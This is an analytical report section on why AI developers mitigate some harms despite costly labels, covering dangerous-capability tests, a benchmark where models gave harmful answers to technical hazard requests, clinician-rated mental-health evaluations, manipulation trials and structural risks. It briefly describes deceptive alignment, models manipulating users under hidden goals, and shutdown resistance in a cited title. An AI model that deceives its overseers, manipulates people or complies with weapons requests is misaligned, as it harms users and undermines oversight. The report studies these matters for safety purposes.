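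Offensive cyber skill is easier to label, because a program can check whether a model broke into a test system. METR's example threshold is a 50% success rate on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Much of the expense is in building the challenges and drawing out the model's full ability. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes tests with flexible compute limits, and weapons tests that allow five attempts. Allowing several attempts makes sense when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

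Cheap labels still influence public tests of these dangers. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoSBENCH* that earlier benchmarks mostly contain dangerous requests that anyone can understand or low-risk tasks such as multiple-choice questions. The researchers collected hazards from official rules, replaced many common names with technical ones, and produced 3,000 requests in six scientific fields. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 84.9% of them and GPT-4.1 to 50.3%. Both models are now old, and selecting only requests that had drawn a harmful answer from weaker models probably raised the rates. Language models wrote most of the variations, so filling a gap that seemed to require expertise was fairly cheap. But the label still records only whether a model complied, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the model's instructions would work.

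Cost also affects how often developers run the expensive tests. Google uses cheaper measures, including general benchmark scores, to decide whether an updated model needs another full assessment. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends reserving the most rigorous and costly evaluations for only some models. This saves specialists' time, but an update that increased a danger without changing the cheaper measures could fail to get a full assessment.

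### Clinicians' labels for mental health

Psychosis, suicidal thinking and unhealthy attachment can be hard for a layperson to recognise in a conversation. For its October 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them wrote ideal replies, analysed or rated the model's replies, or advised on the approach. The table shows what OpenAI reported for each area.

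| Area | Users showing possible signs in a week | Replies in clinicians' comparison | Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians | Automated score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 677 | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 0.15% | 630 | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 507 | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of replies. If half the replies were undesirable, this agreement would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. Under the simple model used earlier for annotators, a majority vote would need five to seven clinicians to be right 97% of the time. At the assumed $25 per specialist judgement, each label would then cost $125 to $175. But more votes wouldn't settle real disagreements about good care. Having one clinician read each of the 1,814 replies would cost only about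 $45,000, so OpenAI could easily afford labels of this quality for testing, even if not for large-scale training.

Finding examples is also expensive. OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment. Someone reading random messages at ten seconds each would need about nine hours to find one. OpenAI therefore relies on automated detection and accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

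The clinicians' results are also a reason to be cautious about cheaper labels. On emotional reliance, failures fell from 50% to 3% of replies in the automated test, a 94% drop, while clinicians found a drop of only 42%. The two comparisons used different older models and different conversations, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated judge was too lenient. But judging by the automated score alone, the problem would have seemed nearly solved.

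Severity explains OpenAI's priorities better than prevalence does, since suicide is fatal and attachment may do little damage. About 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, and about the same share showed signs of heightened attachment. Yet OpenAI had long included suicide and self-harm in its standard tests but added emotional reliance only with this update.

The timing suggests that public pressure mattered too. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The next month the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. OpenAI announced the new tests on 27 October. It was already studying emotional reliance in the spring, so this pressure didn't start the research, but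 it may explain why the research became a standard release test within months. The failed GPT-4o update had also given the company a reason to hurry.

OpenAI has continued to pay for this kind of work. Its 2026 tests covered emotional reliance among teenagers and included a dedicated mental health benchmark. In a separate update, OpenAI describes using "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. In internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries, so the safeguard doesn't seem to reduce user approval much. OpenAI may extend the method to biology or cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention emotional reliance, which also develops over time.

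### Manipulation and the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can help test whether legal duty leads developers to mitigate harms that are costly to label. The code is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can follow it to meet binding duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers who follow the code to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

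Google DeepMind changed its safety framework soon after the code appeared. The first version (Google DeepMind, 2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The AI Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). On 22 September, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

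Legal duty probably made the work more urgent, but it can't fully explain its scale. This sequence fits the idea that law led to expensive measurement, and the company may have prepared before the rules took effect, since developers commented on drafts of the code. But Google DeepMind's researchers had already published a classification of manipulative techniques in 2024. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says the large study was motivated by the difficulty of the problem and doesn't mention the law. The code calls for rigorous evaluations but doesn't prescribe trials with 10,101 people.

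The same legal duty can have less effect, putting a harm on a developer's list without supplying a way to measure it. METR's template, which is based mainly on the code, is an example. METR wrote specific thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, but for manipulation it left a note in which it told developers to define a measurable threshold themselves.

Even the visible part of manipulation takes a lot of work to label. In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight manipulative techniques in Gemini's replies. To check the model's labels, they collected 5,401 crowdworker annotations, plus some from experts, on 499 replies. Even so, they had validated the model only for public policy, so they didn't use it to count techniques in the finance and health conversations.

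In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had told it to manipulate, and 8.8% did when they had given it only the hidden goal. Appeals to fear and guilt, two of the most common techniques, were associated with less success in changing minds, while disparaging an outside group was associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

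Google has released the materials for running such studies, which should make them cheaper for others. Its threshold for manipulation remains "exploratory". In its framework, Google recommends the same level of security against theft for models that reach this threshold as for those that reach the weapons or cyber threshold. But it argues against security measures that would greatly hinder innovation, citing the slower pace of manipulation and society's ability to defend itself.

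That reason concerns the time available to respond, which is hard to separate from the cost of measurement. When harm takes years to appear, researchers wait longer for a label and society has longer to react. A developer who gives slow harms less protection because society has time to react will look much like one who does so because labels take years to arrive. The EU code also treats speed as one mark of a systemic risk, along with harm that is hard to reverse and harm that a few actors can cause.

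The manipulation category mostly does not cover gradual damage to public debate. The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations, criticises the code for mentioning democratic processes mainly under manipulation, and in abstract terms. Its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) asks for concrete threats such as voter suppression. Listing such threats would help against deliberate campaigns, but would help less if millions of ordinary AI answers slowly made people's political views more alike. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their trials, which study one person at a time and only partly address manipulation of groups or societies.

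### Structural risks

In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper on the safety of highly capable AI, Shah and colleagues set aside a class of diffuse harms they call structural risks. Nobody intends these harms, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems. The paper's examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, a weaker sense of achievement as AI does more of people's work, and a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy.

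They leave out structural risks because, they argue, each may need its own approach, many need new norms or institutions, and people may disagree politically about what would count as a solution. They don't give measurement as a reason. They also limit the paper to harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and say that some of their structural examples may not qualify. They describe structural risks as slow enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them, whereas preparing for a sudden severe harm can't wait until the harm is observed.

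Their choice of other topics supports this account. They are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system knowingly pursues a long-term goal that people don't want and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. They hadn't yet seen training give a model an unwanted long-term goal, which is one of the steps that would lead to deceptive alignment, so researchers had no natural examples of the complete harm to label. If the cost of labels had governed their choice of topics, they would have been unlikely to prioritize this one.

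Developers' limited power is a good reason to leave inequality to governments, but a weaker reason to leave companionship to them. Even if developers can't fix every harm from companionship, they decide how warm their chatbots are and whether the chatbots encourage users to see their friends. OpenAI trains against emotional reliance and estimated that its October 2025 update cut undesired replies of this kind by about 80% in everyday use.

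### Comparing the explanations

None of the rival explanations fits every case. The table compares each one with the cases in this section and a few from earlier sections.

| Explanation | Cases it fits | Cases it fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Weapons, cyberattacks, suicide, deceptive alignment | Slurs, which get heavy effort though a single one usually does less damage |
| Prevalence | Sexual content | Psychosis and weapons, which concern few users |
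| Legal duty | Manipulation in Google's framework | Safety frameworks that companies published before the EU rules |
| Reputation | Mental health tests after the lawsuit; silence about energy use | Google's manipulation trials, which followed no comparable scandal |
| Limited power | Inequality and gradual loss of control | Companionship, which a developer can influence through its product |

Severity best explains why some harms receive heavy mitigation despite being costly to label. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) records that Anthropic considers weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that do AI research on their own to be its two most pressing catastrophic risks, and both are expensive to test for. Meta also gave severity as its reason for focusing its automated moderation on the worst violations. Law can't have started the work on weapons. According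 to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a developer piloted the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, almost two years before the EU rules took effect, and eleven other developers followed.

However, law can make the work harder to drop. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that developers following the EU code must have qualified outsiders assess systemic risks, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Reputation can also give companies a reason to run expensive tests. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broader set of evaluations.

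These cases are strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that developers don't mitigate harms that are expensive to label. They are weaker evidence about harms whose labels are slow to collect. Weapons tests need specialists, mental health tests need clinicians who often disagree, and manipulation trials need thousands of participants, but a company can pay for all of these. It can also get the results before a release without following people for months, because specialists grade a task, clinicians judge a reply, and participants report their views straight after a conversation.

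Labeling lost skills does require long studies, and the rival explanations account less well for the low effort to prevent this harm. If students who use a chatbot every evening learn less algebra, the harm could be common. Developers have some control over it, since the chatbot could give hints instead of finished answers. The EU code doesn't list it among the risks that developers must always assess. It might not count as a systemic risk, because such a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a much weaker chatbot can also do homework. Severity could still explain the low effort if the damage is small, but measuring the damage would take the same long studies that produce the labels.

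Label cost can also reduce mitigation by weakening the other motives for acting, even if nobody at the company compares the prices of labels. Lawyers, journalists and regulators can investigate a suicide because it is a single event with a named victim, even when they can't settle how much the chatbot contributed. A student who would have known more algebra without a chatbot has no event to report and may never learn that she lost anything. Her parents have no grounds to sue and newspapers have no story, so the company faces little legal or reputational pressure.

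Regulators could supply some of the missing evidence. At a July 2026 meeting, the EU's AI Office presented analysis of how people use models after release as one input to risk assessment (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, 2026). Such analysis could show how many students ask for finished answers and whether that number is growing, but not what those students can still do alone.
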